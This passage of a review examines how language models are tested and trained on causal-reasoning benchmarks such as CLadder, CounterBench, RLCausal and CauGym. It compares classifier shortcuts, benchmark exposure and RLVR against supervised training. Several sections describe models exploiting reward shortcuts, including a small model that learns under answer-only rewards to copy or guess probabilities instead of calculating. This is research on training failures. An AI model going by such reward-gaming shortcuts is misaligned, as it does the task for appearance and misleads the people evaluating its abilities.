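The forest does no better than guessing on deterministic counterfactuals, while the language models get about 90% right. The cues the forest uses therefore cannot explain the language models' accuracy on these questions.

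The collider-bias scores also fit poorly with the audit's explanation. Collider bias is the worst category for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it should be one of their best if they learned CLadder's patterns during training, since one word determines the answer.

On questions about the effect on the treated, all three models score about ten points below the forest and within 0.3 points of one another. They may disagree with the official answers on the same questions, either because they share a mistake or because some questions are faulty. Dai and colleagues report that some CLadder questions are ambiguous or lack information needed to solve them.

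GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% when it answered immediately and 94.7% when it reasoned first. On deterministic counterfactuals, its scores were 70.1% and 94.0%. Exposure to CLadder during training cannot by itself explain these gaps, because the same model produced both sets of scores. The extra reasoning must have helped, although this could be partly because it let the model apply a learned shortcut more carefully.

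Researchers can also grade the formula a model writes. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) describes a program that checks whether a model's formula for a CLadder question is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. The program accepted more formulas than either an exact text comparison or GPT-4o as a judge. Models can therefore write valid causal formulas that cruder grading rejects, and anyone who argues that models only match patterns would have to explain this.

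### Memorising questions and learning the generator

Researchers often generate fresh benchmark questions so that a model can't succeed by memorising them. But a model can also learn patterns in how the generator writes questions and chooses numbers, and those patterns help it answer new questions from the same generator.

Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this with four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder before. They fine-tuned the models on public CLadder questions and tested them on the newly generated ones. Before fine-tuning, scores ranged from 52.1% for Qwen2.5-3B to 63.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B. Every model scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The training examples gave only the one-word answer, without a worked solution.

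The models improved at similar rates, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning superficial features. But it would also fit any rule simple enough for the smallest model to learn, including the legitimate subtraction of two rates. Still, the models overtook the forest after training on one-word answers, which gave them no demonstration of causal reasoning.

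Frontier models have had many chances to see CLadder. It has been public since 2023, its data has been used in more than 20 other evaluations, and many copies exist online. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on the new set and between 94.1% and 95.2% on four public ones, so it shows no sign of having memorised particular questions. But similar scores are to be expected whether the model has learned the generator's patterns or can reason. Newer models score higher than older ones, but they have had more exposure to the benchmark and are also better at reasoning in general.

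The same difficulty affects claims about generalisation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) reports that 3-billion-parameter models trained on only 100 examples beat larger models on CLadder, including on out-of-distribution questions. The method aims to stop models from relying on familiar events. But if the test questions come from CLadder's generator, they can contain the same numerical patterns as the training questions even when the stories differ.

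### Removing the graph, the numbers and single words

Each CLadder question opens with a statement that no outside factors matter, followed by a description of the causal graph. In their audit, Clarke and colleagues tested removing the statement, the description, and both. Accuracy across five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

A causal question generally has no definite answer without a graph, so they conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning. But the remaining text can reveal the graph. In the alarm question, the probabilities show that the alarm depends on both people and that the wife's behavior depends on her husband's. The final sentence also mentions an effect "through the wife". A reader familiar with such exercises could work out all three arrows from this. Even when the text has fewer hints, everyday knowledge may suggest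 the graph, since few people think that cancer causes smoking.

A good causal reasoner might therefore also lose only a few points. A better test would reverse an arrow while keeping the numbers, as in the supplement example.

The models' scores are harder to explain when probabilities are deleted from the questions. Clarke and colleagues removed only the first probability, then only the second, and then all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Collider-bias questions can be answered without numbers, but they make up only 4% of the test set, too few to account for these scores.

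Real-world knowledge probably explains some of the rest. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced the variable names in CLadder's common-sense questions with symbols such as X1 and X2 and left the graph and the probabilities unchanged. For five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on intervention questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. It fell by 10.7 points on average treatment effects and by 21.3 points on stories about vaccines, but barely fell on questions that already used nonsense words. These models answered yes or no immediately. GPT-5.5, which reasoned first, scored 94.1% on nonsense words, so it does not need familiar names when the question gives the probabilities.

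A model that must answer yes or no to a question with missing numbers can only guess, and it makes sense for it to use whatever clues are left. If correct answers were rewarded, 61% to 71% of these guesses would receive the reward without any calculation. The guesses do not show how the model answers the complete question.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from each marginal-probability question. They gave GPT-5.2 each question 100 times in its original form and 100 times with each deletion. The model always answered one question correctly in its original form, but was almost always wrong after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question about different variables correctly 8% of the time in its original form, and deleting any of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

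Changing "hard-working" to "working" doesn't affect the calculation, so a reversed answer is good evidence of an unreliable process. The problem may mostly affect answers given without extended reasoning, though. GPT-5.2 gets 74.9% of marginal-probability questions right without extended reasoning and 99.1% with it, so few of its answers could reverse this way when it uses extended reasoning.

### A second benchmark, with patterns of its own

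If high CLadder scores came from general causal reasoning, the models should also score well on similar questions from another source. The audit tested this with *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions. The variables have invented names, and the rules normally involve no chance. A typical question gives a series of rules, such as that Vank causes Praf and Praf causes Scud, and asks whether the last event would occur if an earlier one did not. Each question involves five to nine events, and exactly half the answers are yes.

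OpenAI's models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and reasoning did not help. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models' ability does not generalise.

But the forest's 79% on CounterBench casts doubt on the test. The forest was at chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the questions most like CounterBench's. CounterBench has almost no probabilities to compare, so the forest has little to use besides length and wording. If wording alone is enough for that score, CounterBench has strong patterns of its own that predict the answers.

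When every rule has the form "A causes B" or "A and B together cause C", removing an early event prevents everything that depends on it, so the answer is no. The last event can normally still occur only if some rule contains "not" or "or". The forest's inputs include whether each word is present, so it could have learned useful associations between these words and the answers from CLadder without learning to follow a chain of causes.

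The CounterBench paper also gives a reason to suspect the test settings. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 52.8%, much like its 52.2% in the audit, which asked for a one-word answer. Prompts that made the model write out the steps gave very different results:

| Model | Plain prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

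CoIn, the paper's own prompt, takes the model through abduction, intervention and prediction, then has it check each step against the rules. Two PhD students who knew causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions, so most of the official answers seem correct.

GPT-4o could therefore solve most of CounterBench when it wrote out its working. It would be strange if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model that reasons before answering, could not. Its score may be low because it interprets the short question differently, or because it gives nearly the same answer every time, which produces a score of about 50% on a balanced benchmark. GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five question types when Chen, Singh and colleagues used the plain prompt. Running the newer models with CoIn would help to show whether they can reason about counterfactuals. Until someone does, their scores are weak evidence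 that they cannot.

After training on 4,000 CLadder examples, the four fine-tuned models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% on CounterBench, up from about 50%, so some of what they learned transferred. The improvement could come from causal skill or from the same verbal cues that helped the forest.

### Evidence from word counts and altered questions

An earlier study, *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024), was more favorable to CLadder. It tested whether simple features of the text could predict the answers to 19 benchmarks. Classifiers using these features did detectably better than chance on nearly half of them. Clarke and colleagues cite the study as finding CLadder among the benchmarks least open to such shortcuts.

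The two results are compatible because the classifiers received different information. Pacchiardi and colleagues used counts of single words and word pairs, along with measures such as readability. Their logistic regression adds up a separate weight for each feature. It can learn that "decrease" tends to go with "no", but word counts don't show whether the first probability is larger than the second. The audit's forest was given that comparison and could combine it with the wording. CLadder's wording helps little in predicting the answer by itself, but it helps much more when a classifier can also compare the numbers.

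Xu and colleagues tested language models by altering the questions instead. They translated 8,305 CLadder questions into short Python programs, leaving out those on backdoor adjustment and collider bias. They added irrelevant information to some questions. To others they added a statement that one of the probabilities had changed, and reran the program to get the new answer. The best models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families lost about 20% of their accuracy when a probability changed, more than they lost when irrelevant information was added.

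This suggests that the original scores overstated how well those models could work with the numbers. It is weaker evidence about how well they handle causal structure, because the alterations never change an arrow in the causal graph. The alterations also don't always change the answer. In the alarm example, the new statement raises the chance of ringing when nobody sets the alarm from 8% to 25%. The direct effect falls from 0.32 to 0.28, so the answer is still yes, and a model that ignored the new statement would be right. The models also had to answer with only "yes" or "no", so some of the drop in scores may come from revising a calculation without writing it down.

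### What the audit means for training

Clarke and colleagues used only the final word as the fine-tuning target, so their training did not reward reasoning. With RLVR, a model could write out its working, but if the reward depends only on the answer, a valid method and a shortcut that give the same answer still receive the same reward.

Suppose comparing two probabilities gives the right answer to 97% of average-effect questions, roughly the forest's accuracy. Adjusting correctly improves the answer only on the other 3%. If the model makes mistakes in more than 3% of its attempts to adjust, perhaps because adjusting involves more arithmetic, the comparison gets a higher average reward. Training could then improve the model's score while making it worse at adjusting.

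Clarke and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is a generator whose only patterns also hold in the real world. They doubt that anyone can build one without data from real systems. A training generator can still remove the shortcuts its designers know about. Dai and colleagues found that 57.9% of their unfiltered intervention and counterfactual questions could be solved with a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy. For intervention questions, their program deletes the arrows leaving the treatment and checks whether any connection to the outcome remains. If none does, simple subtraction is enough, and the generator rejects many such questions. It should not reject them all, because the model could then learn to adjust every time.

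Asking for a number would also help. In the alarm question, a model that must answer 0.32 has to use how often the wife sets the alarm. A model could still subtract two rates when the graph makes subtraction correct, so the generator would still need graphs where subtraction gives the wrong answer.

The second remedy is to keep the generator and all its questions private. This can work for a benchmark, but RLVR depends on showing the model thousands of the generator's questions. Researchers can instead keep a different generator private for testing, with its own templates, stories and ways of choosing probabilities. High scores on new questions from the training generator would show only that the model had not just memorised the old ones.

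The third is to compare every language model with a simple classifier trained on the same data. For RLVR, researchers could do this before training starts. They could rewrite the collider bias questions if a forest scored 100% on them, and keep the deterministic counterfactual questions if it failed on those. After training, they could report how much better the model scores than the forest on each question type. Clarke and colleagues note that the study behind CauGym, which trained models with both SFT and RLVR, did not investigate whether its large gains came from shortcuts.

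A classifier can only find patterns that its inputs can express. The classifier that used word counts found only weak shortcuts in CLadder, while the forest that used the order and size of the probabilities found stronger ones. A model trained by RLVR receives the whole question, so it may find patterns that neither classifier could represent.

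## RLCausal: calculating with a fully described causal model

Lu and colleagues built RLCausal, a dataset of questions that ask for probabilities, without the stories and yes-or-no answers used in CLadder. Each prompt lists ten variables named v0 to v9, every arrow between them and every probability, so the model doesn't need to recall facts or infer the graph. They trained some models on these questions with RLVR and others with SFT, so their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, provides direct evidence about what reinforcement learning adds.

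### Random graphs and exact answers

The generator starts with a random number of variables that have no causes. It adds the rest one at a time, giving each one or two direct causes from those already in the graph, and then shuffles the names. The shuffle matters because the order of the variables' letters in Corr2Cause may have revealed which way the arrows pointed. Every variable is either 0 or 1, and the generator draws the probabilities at random.

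An association question includes one observation, an intervention question includes one intervention, and a counterfactual question includes one of each. For example, a counterfactual question might ask for the distribution of v3 after someone has observed that v6 is 0 and then set v8 to 1. Each of these three levels has 8,000 training questions about 80 causal models and 8,000 test questions about 200 others.

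The model answers with two probabilities, one for 0 and one for 1. The verifier compares them with the correct pair by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D(p, q) = ½ Σx |p(x) − q(x)|

If everyone took the supplement in the earlier example, the correct pair would be [0.55, 0.45]. An answer of [0.53, 0.47] is at a distance of ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. The verifier rounds both pairs to two decimals and gives a reward of 0.8 if the distance is below 0.01, which after rounding means an exact match. It adds 0.1 if it can extract an answer and another 0.1 if the answer has the right number of entries. The test scoring also accepts a distance of exactly 0.01.

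In many questions, the observation or intervention doesn't change the rounded answer. For example, giving everyone the supplement doesn't change how many people exercise, so a model asked about exercise could ignore the intervention and still be right. For their main analysis, Lu and colleagues dropped such questions from the test set, but not from the training set. This left 3,940 association questions, 2,098 intervention questions and 712 counterfactual questions. The counterfactual group was the smallest, presumably because both the observation and the intervention had to change the answer.

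### Summing all at once or step by step

To answer, a model usually has to sum over variables that the question doesn't mention, which statisticians call marginalization. Take the chain A → B → C → D, and suppose the question is how likely D is to be 1. The brute-force method writes out every combination of the other three variables:

P(D) = ΣA ΣB ΣC P(A) P(B|A) P(C|B) P(D|C)

That makes eight products of four probabilities each. The incremental method rearranges the same sum:

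P(D) = ΣC P(D|C) ΣB P(C|B) ΣA P(B|A) P(A)

The innermost sum gives the distribution of B, after which A is no longer needed. The next sum gives the distribution of C, and the last gives the distribution of D. Each sum takes two products of two probabilities, for a total of six products.

The difference grows quickly with the length of the chain. With ten binary variables, brute force needs 512 products of ten probabilities each, while the incremental method needs 18 products of two. For a chain of n variables with k values each, brute force sums k^(n−1) combinations, while the incremental method takes about n × k² operations, as the course notes *Variable Elimination* explain.

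RLCausal's solver uses the general form of this method, also called variable elimination. For each variable in turn, it multiplies together the tables that include that variable, sums the variable out and keeps the resulting smaller table. If the question includes an observation, the solver fixes that value in the tables and rescales the final answer so that the probabilities add up to one. In a branching graph, eliminating variables in a bad order can produce very large intermediate tables, but a program can easily handle ten binary variables. A language model has to write out the whole calculation, and each extra multiplication makes an error more likely.

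### Scores by model size and question level

Lu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each level of question. For RLVR, they used GRPO with 32 attempts per question. The untrained models reasoned before answering, but the SFT models learned to give the two probabilities immediately. These are the accuracies on the filtered test questions when the training and test levels match.

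| Model | Training | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 7.2% | 16.5% | 3.7% |
| 3B | RLVR | 26.3% | 50.0% | 7.0% |
| 3B | SFT | 36.0% | 56.4% | 10.7% |
| 7B | None | 18.6% | 51.0% | 7.3% |
| 7B | RLVR | 57.4% | 90.4% | 13.6% |
| 7B | SFT | 40.4% | 58.2% | 15.3% |
| 32B | None | 58.7% | 89.4% | 11.0% |
| 32B | RLVR | 78.0% | 97.4% | 16.4% |
| 32B | SFT | 48.0% | 69.8% | 18.1% |

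With the 7B and 32B models, RLVR does much better on association and intervention questions. It does slightly worse on counterfactuals, but those gaps are less than two points on 712 questions and could easily be chance. With the smallest model, RLVR does worse on every type of question.

Some questions need little calculation, which the averages don't show. Lu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of relevant variables, meaning those in the question and any that influence them after the intervention removes the arrows into the variable it sets. Just over half of the filtered intervention questions have only one or two relevant variables. If there is one, the question asks about the variable that was set, so the answer is certain. If there are two, the answer is a row of a probability table in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it.

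The 7B model trained with SFT gets 99.1% of these questions right, but only 13.1% of questions with three or four relevant variables. The 3B model trained with RLVR gets 89.8% and 8.6% right, respectively. About nine-tenths of each model's correct answers on intervention questions therefore come from questions that need no calculation.

The larger RLVR models calculate their answers. Training raised the 7B model's accuracy from 52.0% to 91.6% on questions with three or four relevant variables, and from 16.1% to 58.6% on those with five to ten. The 32B model's accuracy on the hardest group rose from 52.0% to 85.6%. Looser scoring, which accepts answers that are further off, helps the SFT models more than the RLVR models. This suggests that the SFT models learned to estimate the answer without working it out.

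### Why the smallest model stopped calculating

Before training, the 3B model usually attempted a summation and got it wrong. After training, it usually didn't attempt one. The share of sampled intervention responses with no summation rose from 36% to 80%, and it reached 96% on the hardest intervention questions. Lu and colleagues print one response that restates the question, describes what needs to be computed and then gives [0.31, 0.69] without computing anything. When trained for four times as long, the model still didn't calculate, and its accuracy on intervention questions rose only from 50.0% to 52.0%.

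The untrained 3B model answered 23% of the unfiltered intervention questions correctly, so a lack of correct attempts does not fully explain the result. Even on a question that a model gets right only 5% of the time, about four in five groups of 32 attempts contain at least one correct answer. GRPO therefore had many correct answers to reinforce, but few of them came from correct calculations. Copying or guessing a number sometimes gave the right answer, while adding up the terms almost never did, so the reward probably favored copying and guessing. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* describes a similar outcome on two combinatorial problems, where scores improved but training often reinforced superficial rules of thumb.

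*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a more precise way to predict such failures. In experiments in a small artificial world, whether a model learned a new behavior depended on how many groups of attempts were expected to contain a success that used that behavior. Near the threshold for learning, the outcome depended on chance. For RLCausal, a similar prediction would require estimating, before training, how often the model reaches the right answer by actually summing. The role of chance near the threshold is also a reason not to treat 7 billion parameters as a firm boundary, since the boundary might be different in another run or another family of models.

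A simpler rule, from *What Broke & Why* (2026), is to use reinforcement learning on tasks the model already solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time. RLCausal's results don't fit this rule well. The 3B model started at 23% on intervention questions, inside the range, but failed to learn the method. The 32B model started at 84% on the same unfiltered questions, above the range, and still improved to 96%. An average over easy and hard questions can hide both a missing skill and room for improvement.

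Models sometimes solve problems later in training that they failed at first. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 training problems on which all eight of a model's initial attempts had failed. The model solved about 65% of them at least once during training. Some of those successes may come from having more attempts, but a model can also learn a method on easier problems and then apply it to harder ones. The 7B model's progress on large intervention questions may be an example. The 3B model was mostly rewarded for copying on the easier questions, and copying doesn't help on the harder ones.

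### Counterfactuals and the twin network

All the models failed on counterfactual questions, including those that had learned to sum well. The standard method for these questions uses a twin network, which *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) describes. The method makes a second copy of every variable that has causes, but keeps a single copy of the background variables, which represent luck and other hidden conditions. Observations are entered in the first set of variables, which represents what happened. The intervention is applied in the second set, which represents what would have happened, by setting a variable and removing the arrows into it. Ordinary variable elimination on the combined graph then gives the answer.

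The supplement example shows why the two worlds must share their luck. Suppose someone is in poor health, and the question is how likely they would be to be healthy if they had been prevented from taking the supplement. Nobody has said whether they took it. From the tables, the possibilities are:

| Exercises | Took the supplement | Probability, given poor health | Chance of good health without the supplement |
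|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.56 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.04 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.8 |

The first two rows end in zero because the intervention changes nothing for people who weren't taking the supplement. Their random draws are the same in both worlds, so they are still in poor health. For the other two rows, the original probabilities apply because RLCausal assumes a separate draw for each combination of causes. The answer is 0.16 × 0.3 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.24.

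A model that ignored the observation would answer 0.55, the result for an ordinary intervention. A model that used the observation only to lower the chance that the person exercises from 50% to 28% would answer 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.44. This is only part of abduction, which also requires using the observation to infer the person's luck.

Lu and colleagues read a sample of responses from models of different sizes and found none that built a twin network or tried to infer the background variables, before or after training. They then added instructions to the prompt that explained how to build a twin network, including how to make the copies, which variables they share, and where to put the observation and the intervention. Models trained with RLVR using this prompt did no better.

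Counterfactual questions take longer to calculate than questions at the other levels, but the increase is limited. The running time of variable elimination grows exponentially with a graph's treewidth, a measure of how interconnected it is. Han and colleagues prove that if the original graph has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. In the worst case, a counterfactual question therefore takes roughly the square of the time needed for an association or intervention question about the same model. In their tests on random models, the average gap was smaller than one might expect from that bound.

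RLCausal's training questions may have made the problem worse. Only 9% of the counterfactual test questions passed the filter, and the unfiltered training questions came from the same generator. A model could therefore probably ignore the observation, the intervention or both in about nine out of ten training questions and still earn the full reward. The scores on the complete, unfiltered test set support this explanation, since RLVR beats SFT on counterfactuals there by 66.2% to 51.0% at 7B and by 73.3% to 59.2% at 32B. RLVR worked on the kind of question that made up most of the training set, but the models never learned the method that the remaining questions require.

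*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a similar trap mathematically. In one example, a model has to choose between two subtasks at each step, and always choosing the wrong one still earns a reward half the time. RLVR moves the model towards the right choice if it already makes that choice often enough, and otherwise moves it away. Training on filtered counterfactual questions would remove much of the reward for the wrong method, but that might not be enough, because GRPO cannot reinforce the use of a twin network if none of the model's attempts contains one.

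Lu and colleagues also gave the models trained on counterfactuals 790 simpler counterfactual questions, taken from CLadder and rewritten in RLCausal's format. Each question has three or four variables and deterministic rules. RLVR beat SFT at every size, by 64.1% to 48.7% at 3B, 84.9% to 61.1% at 7B and 99.7% to 70.6% at 32B. However, the 32B model had already scored 99.0% before RLVR, which raised its score by only 0.7 points.

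In the paper's example question, variable v1 is 1 if either v0 or v2 is 1. Someone observes that v2 is 0 and then sets v0 to 0, so v1 must be 0. A model can answer by substituting the two values into the rule, without inferring any hidden conditions. A model that succeeds on such questions could still fail on counterfactuals that involve chance, where it has to work out how lucky a person was. RLVR has produced more positive results with counterfactual questions about computer programs, but those are a different kind of task.

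### What changed in the reasoning traces

To find out what RLVR had changed, Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini label 80 reasoning traces per level for each model, before and after training. The labels recorded how the model had summed over the other variables and whether the derivation contained an error, such as assuming two variables were independent or treating an intervention as an observation.

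The clearest change was in how the models summed. On the hardest association questions, the 7B model's use of incremental summation rose from 11% to 68% of traces, while brute force fell from 63% to 1%. For the 32B model, incremental summation rose from 26% to 65%. Nobody had shown the models worked examples of either method. The likely reason is that long sums of long products go wrong more often and so earn less reward.

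The first author checked some of the labels by hand and agreed with o4-mini on 37 of 40 strategy labels and 25 of 30 error labels. Mistakes in the strategy labels at that rate could not produce a change from 11% to 68%. The error labels are less reliable, since about one in six may be wrong. The share of the 7B model's traces with derivation errors fell from 40% to 16% on intervention questions, which is probably a real improvement, and from 68% to 50% on association questions, which is less certain.

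The 32B model's rate of derivation errors stayed at 5% on intervention questions and went from 29% to 28% on association questions, even though accuracy on association questions rose by 19 points. If the labels are roughly right, RLVR probably improved the model's ability to carry out derivations it could already set up more than its knowledge of probability or causation. The likely gains were in choosing shorter sums and copying numbers from the prompt more accurately.

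Arithmetic improved less, partly because of rounding. In one trace, the 7B model calculates 0.22 × 0.51 as 0.1112 instead of 0.1122, but its final answer still rounds to the correct 0.52. The verifier gives such a response full reward, so training doesn't penalize the mistake.

There is good evidence that writing out a derivation affects the model's answer here, although a written derivation may not always show how a model reached its answer. Before any training, the 32B model got 89.4% of intervention questions right when it reasoned first and 55.4% when it answered immediately. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) also reports that RLVR makes reasoning more faithful and less dependent on spurious features, while models trained to imitate another model's reasoning do not show these improvements.

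### Supervised training with reasoning

The main comparison gives RLVR an advantage because only its models may write out their working. Reasoning alone lets the untrained 32B model beat its SFT version on association and intervention questions. For a fairer comparison, Lu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each training question from the 7B model, kept those with the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them.

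| 7B model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with reasoning | 18.6% | 51.0% | 7.3% |
| SFT on answers only | 40.4% | 58.2% | 15.3% |
| SFT on its own correct solutions | 40.4% | 75.8% | 10.3% |
| RLVR | 57.4% | 90.4% | 13.6% |

Training on reasoning, through SFT on sampled solutions, closes a little over half of the gap between answer-only SFT and RLVR on intervention questions, but none of the gap on association questions. RLVR keeps its largest lead on intervention questions with five to ten relevant variables, where it scores 58.6%, compared with 21.6% for SFT on sampled solutions.

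Lu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to RLVR training on fresh attempts from the model as it improves. That is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways. RLVR drew about 1.9 million attempts during training, compared with 256,000 for the SFT data. Easy questions also supply more correct solutions than hard ones, so they take up more of the SFT data. Neither kind of SFT used worked solutions from a stronger model or the exact solver, though such solutions could have demonstrated variable elimination on the hardest questions.

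### Transfer between question levels

If RLVR taught a separate method for each level, a model trained on one level should improve little on the others. The 7B model improved on all three whichever level it trained on:

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on association | Trained on intervention | Trained on counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 18.6% | 57.4% | 39.7% | 40.9% |
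| Intervention | 51.0% | 87.5% | 90.4% | 86.3% |
| Counterfactual | 7.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% | 13.6% |

RLVR also beat answer-only SFT in every such transfer at 7B and 32B, while the results at 3B were mixed. The 7B model trained with RLVR lost one comparison against SFT on sampled solutions. When both models were trained on interventions and tested on association questions, the RLVR model scored 39.7% and the SFT model scored 42.1%.

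Training on counterfactuals prepared the models for intervention questions almost as well as training on interventions did. It prepared them for counterfactual questions no better than training on association questions did. The skill that transferred between levels was most likely summing over variables, which all three levels need.

The rise from 51.0% to 87.5% on interventions after training only on association questions does not necessarily show that the model understands the difference between setting a variable and observing it. The two give the same answer when nothing in the graph causes the variable. The generator always creates some variables without causes, and the filter keeps questions about setting them as long as the intervention affects the target. Lu and colleagues print one such question among their intervention examples. Separate scores for questions where setting and observing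 give different answers would show how often the models remove the right arrows from the graph.

Even those scores would test causal reasoning only with most of the usual difficulties removed. In a real study, researchers have to decide which variables to include, which way the arrows point and whether there could be a hidden confounder. RLCausal's prompt specifies all of this. RLVR improved the derivation and arithmetic that follow, but none of the tests measured whether the trained models had become better at discovering a graph or choosing the assumptions behind one.

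## CauGym: estimating causal effects

The supervised training on RLCausal did not use worked solutions from a stronger model, so it was unclear whether good solutions could replace reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues made that comparison in CauGym, where they trained the same 14-billion-parameter model in five ways. The model reached 70.2% accuracy with SFT on worked solutions and 93.5% with GRPO. OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4% without training on the task.

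These scores are for the numerical questions in CaLM, a benchmark that Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*. CauGym's training questions follow CaLM's construction method and question templates, so the trained models had practice on this kind of question that o3 did not have. Part of the gap between them and o3 could therefore come from learning CaLM's answer format and sign conventions.

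### Seven causal quantities

Every question asks for one of seven quantities, each comparing an outcome with and without a treatment. Several involve a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. The values below are for the reversed supplement example, in which exercise is a mediator because the supplement gives people the energy to exercise.

| Quantity | What it measures | Supplement example |
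|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect (ATE) | The change in the outcome's chance if everyone got the treatment instead of no one | +0.20 |
| Controlled direct effect (CDE) | The same change with the mediator fixed at a chosen value | −0.10 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | The same change if the mediator stayed as it would be without treatment | −0.10 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | The change if only the mediator moved, to where the treatment would put it | +0.30 |
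| Effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) | How treated people fared, minus how they would have fared untreated | +0.20 |
| Probability of necessity (PN) | Among treated people with the outcome, the share who would have lacked it untreated | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | Among untreated people without the outcome, the share who would have had it if treated | Between 1/3 and 1 |

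The supplement does a little harm directly but gets many people exercising, so its total effect is positive. Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, but they do here because the direct harm is the same for exercisers and non-exercisers.

The last two quantities are ranges because population probabilities don't determine how a person's outcome with the treatment relates to their outcome without it. CauGym therefore asks for the upper or lower bound. In a CaLM question, for instance, the weather would be dry with probability 0.6861 if humidity were low. Cases with low humidity and dry weather make up 0.4408 of all cases. The other 0.2453 must be cases with high humidity that would have been dry if humidity had been low. Humid, wet cases make up only 0.0168, so all of them could belong to that group, and the upper bound of the probability of necessity is 1.

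Five of the seven quantities are counterfactual, but none requires the kind of abduction that defeated the models on RLCausal. The effect on the treated is backdoor adjustment with different weights:

ETT = Σz [P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) − P(Y=1 | X=0, Z=z)] × P(Z=z | X=1)

The average covers only the people who got the treatment. A model that knows the formula can compute it without inferring the chance factors that affected any individual's outcome, so high scores on CauGym's counterfactual questions don't contradict the failures on RLCausal.

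### From a random graph to a four-decimal answer

The generator draws random graphs with up to ten variables. Some graphs have realistic variable names and plausible causal links, some have realistic names but shuffled links, and others use invented four-letter words as names. Each direct cause of a variable has a random weight. The generator adds up the weights of the causes that are present and converts the sum into a probability for that variable. It then simulates many cases and counts frequencies to get the probabilities for the prompt. DoWhy, an open-source library for causal inference, finds the mediators and the variables to adjust for. Templates produce the question and a step-by-step solution.

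One test question asks for the direct effect of market demand on stress, with work-life balance and physical health held fixed. Talent is a confounder. The prompt gives the chance of low stress at each level of demand, separately for low and high talent, along with the share of people at each talent level. The effect of low demand is

0.6188 × (0.7671 − 0.8770) + 0.3812 × (0.7114 − 0.8610) ≈ −0.1250

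Low demand makes low stress less likely, so the answer is "no" and −0.1250. A model could get the "no" by comparing the rates within either talent group, but it needs both groups and their weights to calculate the number. Questions about necessity and sufficiency require only a number.

However, the standard prompts appear to list only the probabilities that the solution needs, which largely reveals what to adjust for. In this question, adjusting for weather would also be valid, because talent affects stress only through weather and market demand. But the prompt gives no probabilities for weather, so a model can choose talent without examining the graph. Similarly, a model can subtract if a prompt lists two rates, or take a weighted average if it lists rates for separate groups and the size of each group.

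### Five ways to train the same model

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. A small amount of SFT raised its score from 27.2% to 51.0%, and each of the five methods started from this SFT model. GRPO raised the score by another 42.5 points, for a total gain of 66.3 points over the original model. The paper's text describes the 42.5 points as the gain over the original model, but its results table shows that they are the gain over the SFT model.

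| Training after the shared start | What the model learned from | Accuracy on CaLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.0% |
| SFT | 3,500 worked solutions | 70.2% |
| DPO | 3,500 pairs of a good and a bad solution | 52.4% |
| KTO | 7,000 solutions, each labelled good or bad | 57.4% |
| PPO | Its own attempts at 3,500 questions | 92.1% |
| GRPO | Its own attempts at 3,500 questions | 93.5% |

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trained on both good and bad solutions. The good ones were the same kind of worked solutions used for SFT, rewritten by DeepSeek-R1, and the bad ones were DeepSeek-R1's unaided attempts. DPO trains a model to prefer the good solution in each pair, while KTO uses solutions individually labeled good or bad. Neither method checks the model's own attempts during training.

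Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that needs a second network, checks the model's own attempts, as GRPO does. The two finished within 1.4 points of each other, and PPO was slightly better on necessity and sufficiency. So learning from the model's own attempts mattered much more than the choice between the two algorithms. DPO and KTO may have helped so little because the bad solutions they used contained another model's mistakes.

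This comparison is fairer to SFT than RLCausal's main comparison because the SFT training text included reasoning, but it is still uneven. SFT used one solution per question, while GRPO sampled a group of attempts for each. Chen and colleagues also report using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for SFT but don't mention it for GRPO.

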